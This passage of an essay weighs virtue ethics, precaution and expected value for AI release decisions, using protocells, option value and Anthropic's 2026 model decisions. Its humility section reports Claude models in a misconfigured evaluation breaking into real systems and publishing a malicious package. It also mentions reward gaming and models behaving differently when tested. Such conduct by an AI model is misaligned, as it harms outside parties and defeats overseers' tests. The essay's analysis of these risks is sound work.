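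Ross and Athanassoulis contrast Ford's decision with the conduct of one of its engineers, Lou Tubben. Worried about the fuel tanks, Tubben asked his boss for permission to prepare a presentation on safer designs. His boss agreed, set a date and invited all the company's engineers and the main production planners. Only Tubben and his boss came. Ross and Athanassoulis think engineers' profession gives them special reasons to care about safety, and AI developers could plausibly have such reasons too.

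### Perception and practical wisdom

People must notice what matters before they can judge a risk well. Athanassoulis and Ross imagine a woman who puts her handbag on the floor of a café, where a thief takes it. She can say that she lost her bag, which emphasizes her carelessness, or that someone stole it, which emphasizes the wrong done to her. Both descriptions are true, but they suggest different views of who is responsible. Similarly, a developer that cuts testing short might say that a rival forced it to, or that it chose to match the rival's schedule. The first description makes it easy to overlook the developer's control over the decision.

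Practical wisdom is the ability to weigh these features against each other. It draws on reason, moral imagination and well-trained emotions, and people acquire it by watching others who judge well, by practice and by reflection. According to Structure magazine's summary of a later chapter, Ross and Athanassoulis write that someone with practical wisdom feels the right emotions to the right degree. On this view, an executive who felt no fear about a possible catastrophe would lack part of practical wisdom, even if their calculations were good.

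In the same chapter, Ross and Athanassoulis admit that a formula for such decisions "would be convenient," but they deny that there can be one, because the importance of each feature depends on the others. Walking home through a rough neighborhood may be a reasonable risk for an adult alone, but not for the same adult with four young children. A rule could include an exception for children, but other situations would call for further exceptions, and someone would still have to recognize them. The lack of a formula worries critics who want a rule that companies and regulators can apply.

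### Some cautious generalizations

Athanassoulis and Ross offer some generalizations to guide judgment, not replace it. When a decision puts people other than the decision-maker at risk, the respect owed to those people is a strong reason to refrain, though their consent or involvement can weaken that reason. People should be more reluctant to risk severe, lasting and widespread harm than minor harm to a few, even if the severe harm is very unlikely. A risk is also harder to justify when there is a safer way to achieve the same goal.

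They also think probability matters, because it affects what people can reasonably expect. Someone who does something that will probably hurt others acts expecting to hurt them, while someone who runs a small risk can reasonably hope that no one will be hurt.

They make an exception for nuclear power. A serious accident at a nuclear plant is unlikely, but the consequences would be so terrible that, in their view, decision makers are right to give the low probability little weight. They write that some outcomes "ought never (or almost never) to be risked," and in a footnote they call this an example of the precautionary principle.

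If people must never risk a catastrophe, a developer has to hold back any system that might cause one, as under maximin. "Almost never" allows exceptions, so someone has to decide when they arise. Athanassoulis and Ross discuss a possible exception. Fossil fuels once seemed a good alternative to nuclear power, but climate change means that both options now involve serious harm. In their paper on engineering, they say there is no consensus about nuclear risk, partly because people differ in how bad they think an accident would be and how cautious they are. The case shows why a low probability is not enough to justify a risk, though it does not show that a small chance of disaster always outweighs everything else.

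### What the release example leaves out

Suppose two developers each have a system with a 1% chance of being dangerous, and each plans a staged release. Their payoff tables are identical, so both plans have an expected value of 69.1 and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The first developer's system helps hospitals find treatments. This developer has published its test results, obtained the agreement of an elected government and accepted liability for any harm. The second developer sells entertainment, has hidden a worrying test result and wants to launch a month before a rival. On Athanassoulis and Ross's account, the second release is clearly unreasonable, while the first may be defensible.

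To judge a release, they would need to know several things that are not in the table:

- who makes the decision, and whether they would bear any of the harm
- whether the people at risk, including those who never use the system, know about the danger and have any say
- what the 100 units of benefit consist of, and who would receive them
- why the developer wants to release the system now
- whether there is a safer way to get most of the same benefits
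- whether a loss of 10,000 units stands for a costly accident or for something that people should almost never risk

The generalization about safer alternatives is somewhat persuasive even without these facts. When *p* is 0.1%, immediate release has a slightly higher expected value than staged release, 89.9 compared with 87.9. But staged release carries only a fifth of the risk, and it still delivers 90% of the benefit if the system is safe. A virtuous developer would need a good reason to choose immediate release instead. The missing 10% might be such a reason if it consisted of the lives of patients who could not wait.

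Staging also gives some of the people at risk more of a say, because the first users can volunteer after learning about the dangers. But their consent does not cover everyone else, and if the tests miss a danger that spreads beyond the first users, people who never volunteered will suffer too.

### Could a consequentialist count the same things?

A consequentialist could add these factors to the table. If imposing a risk on people without their consent is bad in itself, it can have a negative value. A penalty of 80 units would lower the value of the entertainment company's staged release from 69.1 to −10.9, and holding would then be better. Athanassoulis and Ross partly concede that sophisticated versions of consequentialism may well be able to use the same insights.

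Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, gives virtue ethics a formula for judging acts under uncertainty. He measures how far each act falls short of virtues such as justice and beneficence in each possible situation, weights these shortfalls by the importance of the virtue and the probability of the situation, and adds them up. The best act is the one with the lowest total, which is its expected degree of vice. People can reasonably weight the virtues differently within limits, and an act is wrong only if it does worse than some alternative on every reasonable weighting.

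In one of Wedgwood's examples, a demon offers a darts player a deal. If the player throws and hits the bullseye, 10,000 people will get a small reward. If the player throws and misses, the demon will kill an innocent person. The player can also walk away. Wedgwood gives a miss 10 points of vice, 8 for injustice and 2 for failing to help the 10,000. Walking away gets only the 2 points for failing to help. With a 50% chance of hitting the bullseye, throwing has an expected vice of 5, so the player should walk away.

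The same numbers, though, imply that the player should throw once the chance of hitting exceeds 80%. Few people would accept a nearly one-in-five chance of killing someone to win small prizes for others. Wedgwood's numbers are only illustrations, and a larger penalty for injustice would solve the problem, but people must already have judged the case to know how large the penalty should be. This supports a weaker version of Athanassoulis and Ross's claim, that there can be a formula but choosing its numbers takes practical wisdom.

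Wedgwood also describes a case where virtue ethics disagrees with any consequentialism that gives no special weight to who does what. Suppose you can prevent me from killing one person only by killing another. The outcomes are equally good, since one person kills and one person dies either way, but it would be unjust for you to kill. Now suppose a developer releases a dangerous system only because a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous one. If the results would be the same, this kind of consequentialist would judge releasing and not releasing the system to be equally good, but a virtue ethicist can still tell the developer not to release it.

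A consequentialist can match even this verdict by letting each person give extra weight to their own wrongdoing. The two theories would then disagree only about why the act is wrong. Wedgwood thinks this difference is fundamental, because virtue ethics explains the verdict by the badness of the act itself rather than the badness of the world it leads to. For a developer deciding on a release, it matters much more that someone considers these factors than which theory explains them.

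### What the people at risk could say

Someone harmed by a failed release might accept that the developer deliberated carefully and had good reasons, and still say that it had no right to risk other people's lives.

Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that this complaint does not depend on the gambler's intentions. In a hypothetical version of Russian roulette, the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which contains a single bullet. The chance of death is only 1 in 600,000. Making toast also carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. Yet people could justifiably use force to stop the roulette player but not the person making toast.

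Suppose the player's toaster is broken, and someone offers a slice of toast in return for pulling the trigger. The player now wants only toast, like the person next door, but pulling the trigger is hardly any better than before. Conversely, someone who switches on a toaster purely to put a neighbor in slight danger has a nasty motive, but the neighbor would not be entitled to smash the toaster.

Athanassoulis and Ross can accept both verdicts. Risking a stranger's life for toast is callous, and the stranger has no say and no share in the benefit. They also judge acts separately from character, so they can say the malicious neighbor does something acceptable for a bad reason. But their account focuses on the person taking the risk, and it is less clear how it explains the victim's right to fight back.

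Smith explains this by proposing that people have a right not to face harm that would be a normal result of someone else's act. A result is normal if it would need no special explanation, however improbable it is. The gun going off would need none, because the bullet had to be somewhere, but a fatal fire from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith tentatively suggests that this matters because outside factors reduce a person's responsibility for the result. Probability still counts, so adding revolvers makes the game less bad, but it never makes it as innocent as making toast.

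Whether an AI catastrophe would be normal in this sense depends on how it came about. Releasing a system looks like picking up one of the revolvers if developers cannot tell what goals it has learned, but more like using the toaster if a catastrophe would require several independent safeguards to fail. In the release example, the tests miss two in ten dangerous systems, so a catastrophe after a passed test would need little further explanation. The people at risk would then have a strong complaint even if *p* were small. Very good reasons might still outweigh that complaint, just as someone may take another person's medicine without permission if that is the only way to save a life.

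Ross and Athanassoulis say an engineer should consider whether any reasonable person could object to the risk, and that a good objection should probably be decisive. With AI, there may be good objections on both sides. A healthy 20-year-old could object to the release, and a patient whose disease the system might cure could object to the delay. If every good objection were decisive, the developer could do nothing, which is the problem Sunstein found in strong versions of the precautionary principle. But some objections are weaker than others. The patient has less reason to object to three months of testing than to a permanent ban, and the 20-year-old has less reason to object to a thoroughly tested system than to an untested one.

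## What humility, courage and prudence ask of an AI developer

How well someone weighs the patient's objection against the 20-year-old's depends partly on their character. Vallor (2016), a philosopher of technology, begins a book about character with a 2014 open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. She responds to such warnings by arguing that people need to cultivate a special kind of moral character together, which she describes through twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, justice, humility, courage and wisdom.

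### Why Vallor thinks technology changes the virtues

Vallor favors virtue ethics mainly because technology now changes societies faster than people can understand the changes, a condition she calls technosocial opacity. *Technology and the Virtues* (2018), a review with the same title as her book, explains how this weakens two rival theories. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles that everyone could follow. To apply this test to an unfinished technology, you have to picture a world in which everyone uses it, and nobody can picture that world clearly. Utilitarians need reliable probabilities for the outcomes, and nobody has those either. Vallor thinks virtues suffer less from this problem because they are habits of noticing and responding, which people can bring to situations they did not foresee.

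She compares the virtues to "a blind man's cane," in a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *virtue ethics on the cusp of virtual reality*. A cane finds obstacles a step or two ahead, which is enough for someone who walks slowly and can stop but little help to someone who is running.

A utilitarian can answer that opacity is a problem for virtue ethics too, because a developer who cannot tell what a system will do will struggle to tell whether to be bold or restrained. Vallor's argument works better for simple habits such as checking equipment, admitting mistakes and stopping when something looks wrong, because these help under almost any forecast.

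Vallor draws these virtues from the old traditions of Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, but people have always had to relearn what honesty or courage required when their tools changed. They have a lot to relearn with AI, because a company cannot fully inspect a trained model and may expose millions of strangers to it in a day, whereas a carpenter can inspect a chair and may know the buyer.

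### Humility about what tests can show

By Vallor's definition, humble people recognize the real limits of their technological knowledge and ability. They still wonder at the universe's power to surprise them and do not assume that new technology always brings more control.

One vice is blind techno-optimism, which, in the passage that *Technology and the Virtues* quotes, includes the belief that more and better technology can always fix unexpected harm. The opposite vice is an equally blind techno-pessimism, the assumption that the gains from new technology rarely justify the risks. An optimistic developer skips a test, expecting engineers to patch the system later. A pessimistic developer sees no reason to test a powerful system because they think the tests can't teach anyone anything.

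Before a release, a humble developer tells regulators and users what its tests could not have shown. For example, if a system completes 300 independent trial runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is still about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, which may be false if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

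In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about whether some of its tests were connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In six of 141,006 runs, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. One model also published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

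Anthropic was also too confident in its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company admitted, too, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. The company deserves some credit for continuing to look and for publishing the corrections. The damage happened during testing, so holding a system back for more tests is not perfectly safe, although the release example assumes it is.

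### Courage and its price

Vallor defines courage as "a reliable disposition toward intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of new technology. Under this definition, cowardice can also involve too little hope, and rashness too much.

A developer can lack courage whether it launches quickly or slowly. A company that exposes strangers to danger for its own profit is hardly brave, since other people carry most of the risk. Fear of a rival may lead one company to cut its tests short, while fear of bad headlines may lead another to shelve a harmless product. Both companies lack courage because their fear is out of proportion to the real danger.

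For Vallor, moral courage often means giving up something comfortable. She borrows an example from the Confucian philosopher Mengzi of a starving beggar who refuses food offered with abuse, because the beggar can bear more hunger but not more humiliation. Mengzi thought most people live too comfortably to notice threats to their dignity. When they have to choose, they give up moral respectability rather than lose some comfort.

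Courage at an AI company might mean risking a lead over competitors, a bonus or the good opinion of colleagues. An executive shows it by missing a launch date when the tests are not finished, and an engineer shows it by reporting a bad result that managers do not want to hear. Speaking up is not always enough, as Lou Tubben found when almost nobody at Ford came to his presentation. A company therefore also needs managers brave enough to listen to news that will cost them money.

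Some of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 did require sacrifices. By its own account, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. In February it had thrown away three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. These were modest sacrifices compared with withholding a finished model for a year. They also came before the company discovered the July incidents, and courage did not help with a danger nobody had noticed. Anthropic concedes that the security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

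### Prudence and the length of a delay

Vallor's last virtue, technomoral wisdom, is the ability to use all the others together. It includes what she calls prudential judgment, the skill of choosing good means to a good end in a particular situation. That skill is the closest match to prudence, or practical wisdom.

Aristotle treated practical wisdom as the skill that finds the mean for the other virtues, not as a mean between two vices. People can still fail at it in two opposite ways, by acting before they have thought enough or by thinking so long that they never act. He also warned about cleverness, the skill of reaching any goal, good or bad. A clever but unwise developer could, for example, design safety tests that its system is sure to pass.

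A prudent developer asks what each further delay would achieve. In the release example with a 4% probability of danger, staged release has an expected value of 6.4. Suppose one more month of work would halve the share of dangerous systems that the tests miss, from 20% to 10%, and lower the benefit of a safe system from 90 to 85. The expected value would rise to 0.96 × 85 − 0.04 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 41.6. If a second month would reduce the missed share only to 9% and lower the benefit by another 5, the expected value would fall slightly to 40.8. The developer should wait one month and then go ahead with the staged release.

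Anyone who maximizes expected value would give the same advice. Prudence matters before the calculation, when someone must judge whether another month of testing would halve the misses and who would suffer from the wait. It also matters afterward, because people who have postponed a decision once often find it easy to postpone it again. A developer can guard against this by announcing at the start what it will test and which results would end the delay.

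### Artificial cells and decisions in the dark

Before AI became the main case, philosophers argued about whether virtue or precaution should guide another new technology, the artificial cell, or protocell. BioMIP's *What are artificial cells?* defines it as a self-assembling, self-reproducing chemical system that people create without simply modifying a living organism. It has a boundary that holds it together, takes energy and materials from its surroundings, and carries chemical information that it can pass on with mutations.

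In the preface to *The Ethics of Protocells*, a collection of essays, Bedau and Parke (2009) expected the first protocells within a few years. Sullins (2012), reviewing the book, mentions medicines and new materials among the hoped-for uses. The fear was that protocells might escape from a laboratory, multiply rapidly and evolve.

In one chapter, Mark Bedau and Mark Triant first dismiss objections to the very idea of making life, such as that scientists would be playing God. They then argue that people deciding about artificial cells largely don't know what any of their options would lead to, and they call such choices "decisions in the dark." The benefits are as uncertain as the harms, since the cells might escape and cause a disaster but might also provide treatments that nothing else could.

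Bedau and Triant therefore advise against using the precautionary principle for these decisions, because it leaves out too much of what a virtuous decision requires. They want decision-makers to have courage as well as caution, at least when the potential benefits are substantial. Sullins stresses that they mean Aristotle's courage, which he describes as careful and resolute rather than foolhardy. Notes for a course at the Online Ethics Center raise two good questions about the argument: whether the decisions are really made as much in the dark as Bedau and Triant suggest, and whether the two strike the right balance between caution and courage.

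In another chapter, Emily Parke and Bedau review the known criticisms of the precautionary principle and, according to Sullins, find that only one applies to protocells. Protocells are so new that a committee could not compare their costs and benefits in the usual way. Parke and Bedau conclude that the principle should not lead scientists to abandon the research but can still support strong oversight. Bedau's two chapters are compatible if the first rejects only strong versions of precaution, and Sullins does describe its target as "too strong adherence" to the principle.

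### Sandin's cautious agent

In a chapter in the same book, Per Sandin tries to keep the precautionary principle by basing it on the virtue of caution. Many virtue ethicists say that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Sandin replaces the virtuous person with a cautious one.

Treating caution as a virtue requires no fixed threshold for harm or evidence. A cautious pharmacist double-checks a dangerous prescription but not a packet of cough drops, and doesn't need a written rule to tell them apart. The same flexibility could suit AI, where a cautious developer might release a spelling checker immediately but spend a year testing a system that can design viruses.

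But the proposal has a problem when caution conflicts with other virtues. If the cautious agent lacks courage, following the rule will lead to timid decisions, such as withholding a medically valuable system because of a remote danger. If the agent also has courage, justice and practical wisdom, following the rule means doing what a fully virtuous person would do, and the word "cautious" adds very little.

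In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience*, Knutsson and Munthe argue that a decent person at least pays attention to animals that might be able to suffer, such as insects and snails, and is careful about how they fare. It would be easy to accept a similar claim about AI, that a decent developer would look into a plausible danger and take it seriously. But this claim alone would not determine how long to delay a release.

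### Holm's question for regulators

In 2019, the philosopher Holm objected that it is unclear what Bedau and Triant's approach would mean for a regulator, and raised the same objection to Sandin. A regulator has to approve an experiment, forbid it or attach conditions. A regulator who is told to be courageous and cautious still does not know which to do, especially when the two virtues seem to conflict.

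Holm notes that virtue ethicists disagree about what happens when virtues conflict. Some think a wise person balances the virtues against each other. Others think the virtue that fits the situation "silences" the competing considerations, so they no longer count as reasons. On the first view, a regulator would weigh a promising treatment against the danger of an escape. On the second, the regulator might have to disregard one of them completely, but would still need to know which one.

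Holm prefers Steel's account of precaution, which requires precaution to give consistent advice. He thinks the deeper complaint behind Bedau and Triant's argument is that precaution forbids every option, and that Steel has a strong answer to it. But he worries that the same incoherence could return within Steel's account.

A dispute in the United States supports Holm's concern, because both sides could have called their position prudent. In 2010, a presidential commission on bioethics recommended "prudent vigilance" toward synthetic biology and saw no need for new federal regulations. According to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*, 58 environmental, public interest and religious groups objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, and demanded strong federal oversight.

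Virtue can help people design rules that others can follow. *Social and ethical checkpoints for bottom-up synthetic biology, or protocells* (Bedau, Parke and colleagues, 2009) identifies six points in the development of protocells at which scientists and regulators should stop to consider particular issues, and ties ten recommendations to them. A laboratory can follow such a schedule whether or not its director is a good person. Like the staged release of an AI system, the schedule lets its designers combine courage with caution, because work continues but pauses for review.

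The National Academies' more recent *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) ties the containment and oversight a synthetic cell needs to whether it contains genetic material, whether it can replicate, where people intend to use it, and whether it raises biosecurity concerns. None of these criteria concerns anyone's character, which supports Holm. Researchers took years to learn which features of a cell mattered, so their earlier ignorance was partly temporary. An AI regulator could use similar criteria, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers, what it can do without human approval, and whether its developer can withdraw it.

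### Jonas and the use of fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role than Bedau and Triant would. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people the power to affect the distant future without the knowledge to predict how. Under his "heuristics of fear," people have a duty to picture the long-term harm a technology could do and to let the picture move them, because they often understand what they value only when they imagine losing it.

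Jonas also held that when predictions conflict and the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to escape a supreme evil, but not to reach a supreme good, because people can live without a supreme good.

On this view, it would be wrong to run a serious risk of extinction for wealth or a 1,400-year lifespan. The exception for escaping a supreme evil could apply if AI were the only defense against another threat to humanity's survival. Curing a fatal disease would not qualify, because humanity survives such diseases, even though they are a terrible evil for the patient. This conclusion is harsh on patients, and someone with a person-affecting view has good reason to reject it.

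Fear can also mislead. An AI takeover is easy to picture, while the deaths of patients who waited too long for a treatment happen one at a time and seem ordinary. A developer with the intelligent fear and hope Vallor describes would give each harm appropriate weight. Jonas's advice about imagination is more persuasive than his rule for choosing between forecasts. A developer who has to describe in detail how a release could go wrong may find dangers that a list of passed tests would not reveal, and can then investigate how likely they are.

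### How far the AI case resembles the protocell case

Artificial cells and advanced AI could both spread beyond the place where people made them, and both could bring great benefits. Nobody has experience with the most capable versions of either. But they differ in three ways, each of which affects how much courage a developer should show.

First, AI developers are less in the dark, because they have detailed records of how their models behave, whereas nobody had a protocell to examine in 2009. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A developer about to release a slightly improved model can learn a lot from these records, so Bedau and Triant's argument hardly applies. It applies better to a system that designs its own successors, because those successors might behave quite differently from anything in the records.

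Second, some mistakes with AI are easier to undo. A protocell that reproduced in the wild would be very hard to recall. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though it cannot undo harm the model has already done or recall stolen copies. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall the model at all. A courageous developer can therefore reasonably move faster with a model it controls than with one whose weights it publishes.

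The third difference concerns temptation. Aristotle advised people to notice which extreme attracts them and pull themselves the other way, as a carpenter straightens a warped plank by bending it in the opposite direction. Bedau and Triant feared that public anxiety would stop valuable research, so they asked for more boldness. AI companies with impatient investors and close rivals, by contrast, are under strong pressure to release quickly. If Aristotle is right, they should distrust their own arguments for speed and lean toward caution.

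A regulator may have the opposite temptation. Officials take the blame when a product they approved kills people, but seldom when people die for lack of a product they blocked. A regulator following the same advice would therefore lean toward approval. A company and its regulator can thus apply one principle to the same system and reach different conclusions. They may still make better decisions this way if each corrects for its own bias and the two share their evidence.

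### What the virtues change in the release example

The release example assumes that the developer always stops when a test fails. Let *c* be the chance that the tests catch a dangerous system and *s* the chance that the developer then really stops. The expected value of staged release becomes

90 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

and it is better than holding when

*c* × *s* > 1 − 0.009 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

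The table shows what this requires at different probabilities of danger.

| Probability of danger | Smallest *c* × *s* that makes staged release better than holding | How often the developer must stop if the tests catch 8 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 14% of the time |
| 2% | 56% | 70% |
| 3% | 71% | 89% |
| 4% | 78% | 98% |

When the danger is 1%, even a developer who usually ignores bad results does better to stage the release than to hold the system. At 4%, staging is better only if the developer is almost certain to stop when results are bad. A company that has promised investors a launch date may be less likely to stop, in which case it should hold the system even though the original calculation favored staged release. The right decision therefore depends partly on the developer's courage, and a regulator can ask for evidence of it. The developer could show that it has stopped before,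 or give an outside body the power to halt the release.

Humility matters in the same way, because overrating the tests does as much damage as ignoring them. If the tests catch only 7 dangerous systems in 10 instead of 8, staged release is worse than holding when *p* is 4%, even for a developer who always stops. Immediate release is the best option only when *p* is below about 0.12%. A humble developer would rarely trust an estimate that precise for the most capable system it has built, so it would stage the release anyway.

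When *p* is above 4.3%, prudence favors holding the system back and looking for ways to improve the tests. If the tests caught 9 in 10 dangerous systems and the developer always stopped, staged release would be the better choice up to a *p* of about 8.3%.

The virtues do not settle every case. If we know only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 10%, two developers could both be honest about the tests, willing to lose money and careful about the patients who are waiting, yet one might release the system in stages while the other holds it back. Many virtue ethicists would accept that both are acting well. The people at risk may be less satisfied, since their safety would depend on which developer built the system.

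## Where the approaches agree on the pace of release

Two honest and brave developers are more likely to agree if both can estimate the danger at about 1%. In the release example, that estimate gives immediate release an expected value of −1, staged release about 69 and holding 0, so a developer who maximizes expected value stages the release.

A regulator with a proportionate precautionary rule can reach the same answer. When *p* is 1%, immediate release has a 1% chance of catastrophe and staged release a 0.2% chance. A limit of 0.5% therefore rules out immediate release but allows staged release, which brings far more benefit than holding. The answer depends on the limit, though, and Steel's method with very fine limits would favor holding here.

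Virtue ethics also supports staged release. Humble developers know that their tests may have missed something, so they avoid exposing everyone to a new system at once. Courageous developers accept a later launch but don't shelve a useful system out of fear. Staged release is the kind of safer alternative that Athanassoulis and Ross want people to prefer.

Strict maximin is an exception, because it favors holding the system back whenever *p* is above zero. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations may also hold it back, because a large enough loss outweighs the benefits even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.2%.

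### The value of keeping options open

The case for staging draws on a result that economists first proved about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines choices such as whether to preserve a natural area or develop it, as does separate work by Claude Henry from the same year. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the area will be in its natural state, but people will learn more with time.

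Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the benefits in the first and second periods, with 0 standing for preserved land and 1 for developed land. Let θ stand for the facts that people learn just before the second period, and let E mean "the expected value of". The two choices are then worth:

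- Develop now: *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]
- Preserve now and decide later: *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

Only the second line contains a maximum, because only someone who has preserved the land still has a choice to make. An analyst who forgot that information was on its way would fix the second period's use in advance and undervalue preservation. The option value is the amount this analyst would miss:

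E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

This is never negative, since people who learn something can always ignore it and do what they had planned. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision is valuable only if people learn something by waiting and can still change course. In the release example, if a developer rolled the system out gradually but ignored the test results, the rollout would be worth 90 × 0.99 − 10,000 × 0.01 = −10.9 when *p* is 1%, which is worse than immediate release. A developer who had to commit in advance to either a gradual rollout or a hold would do better to hold, for a value of 0. Acting on the test results raises the value from 0 to 69.1, so the full 69.1 is option value.

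Waiting is also not worthwhile if mistakes are easy to undo. If the developer could recall a dangerous system after 100 units of harm instead of 10,000, immediate release would be worth 98 and staged release 88.9.

A single round of tests, even fairly accurate ones, can make no difference to whether a developer should release a system. When *p* is 5%, a system that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it has an expected value of about −15. The developer should therefore hold the system whether it passes or fails.

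The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the same idea in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if waiting cannot resolve the ignorance, and that waiting can itself do lasting damage, as with climate change. The chapter found few studies that measured how much option value matters. One study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A developer may likewise learn more from a better estimate of the possible harm than from a refined calculation of when to wait.

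The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line. A company, however, can release a model to any number of users, and some later economists concluded that the result often fails when choices come in degrees. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely, except in two cases they consider unusual. In their version, people who expect to learn more should start at least as close to the most flexible position as people who expect to learn less. If some faults appear only when real people use the system, the most flexible position for an AI developer may be a small release rather than none.

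### How long to keep testing

People who agree that a developer should test first can still disagree about when it has tested enough. Suppose the developer in the release example can repeat its tests. Each round catches 8 in 10 of the dangerous systems that are left and takes another 10 units off the benefit of a safe one. When *p* is 1%, the results are:

| Rounds of tests before full release | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
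|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 69.1 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 75.2 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 68.5 |

Someone who maximizes expected value releases the system after two clean rounds. A regulator would require one round if its limit were 0.25% and three if it were 0.01%. Maximin never allows the release, however many rounds the system passes. A virtue ethicist would consider who is waiting, since patients with a fatal illness could fairly object to the second round, while the customers of an entertainment company could hardly object to the third.

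During the first round, followers of all three approaches want to keep the system from the general public. Their disagreement appears only when good results come in.

The best number of rounds also rises with the danger. When *p* is 5%, one round is worth −14.5 but three are worth 62.5, so a developer patient enough to run three can do better by releasing the system than by withholding it permanently. These figures assume that the rounds are independent. If the second round misses a danger for the same reason the first did, it adds delay but no information. Bostrom's model of testing, in which passes bring a launch forward and failures delay it, also depends on how much each test reveals.

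### Claude Mythos Preview in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Without human help, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic had already used it to identify thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately, and its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

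Anthropic gave organizations that maintain important software access to the model, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. It reasoned that the model's skills would also help attackers if everyone had access to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or a model acting against its developers, remained low. But the company admitted that this conclusion relied increasingly on subjective judgment, because the model had reached the top of many of its objective tests. It had also discovered oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

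Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, mainly in developing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In some early comparisons, the two models had performed equally well, partly because the comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models could nearly complete.

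The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still thought that if such capabilities became widely available, software companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

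This review could not guide the decision in April. It suggests that Anthropic's concern about exploits was reasonable, but it does not give a probability of disaster.

Expected-value reasoning probably supported the restriction. The delay kept a better model from most customers for a few months, while a wave of attacks could have done irreversible damage. Waiting also produced information and gave defenders time to repair flaws, and each repair made a later release less dangerous. But this advantage would not last. If rival developers kept to the trend, they would reach a similar level about seven months later, and attackers might then get the same help elsewhere.

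A proportionate precautionary rule also supported the restriction, because Anthropic had strong evidence of a serious threat and the restriction was a limited remedy. The rule gave much less support to withholding the model from everyone, because defenders would have lost a way to find dangerous flaws before attackers did. The usual maximin argument for withholding it fails for the same reason. If the worst outcome of withholding the model is a devastating attack through a flaw it would have found, then withholding it does not guarantee that disaster is avoided.

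Virtue ethicists could approve of the restriction as an act of restraint, but they would also ask who had a say in it. Anthropic chose its partners, and people who relied on other software had to trust that choice.

Anthropic's reasons are harder to judge. It restricted the model's release although its own scaling policy did not require this, and it gave up sales by doing so. But a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it had not made commercially available. The company could have published the card purely for safety or partly for publicity.

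### Claude Fable 5 in June

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer such capabilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9 it decided that they could, and released Claude Fable 5. Separate AI classifiers check each conversation, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. According to Anthropic, the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company offered Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to its existing partners.

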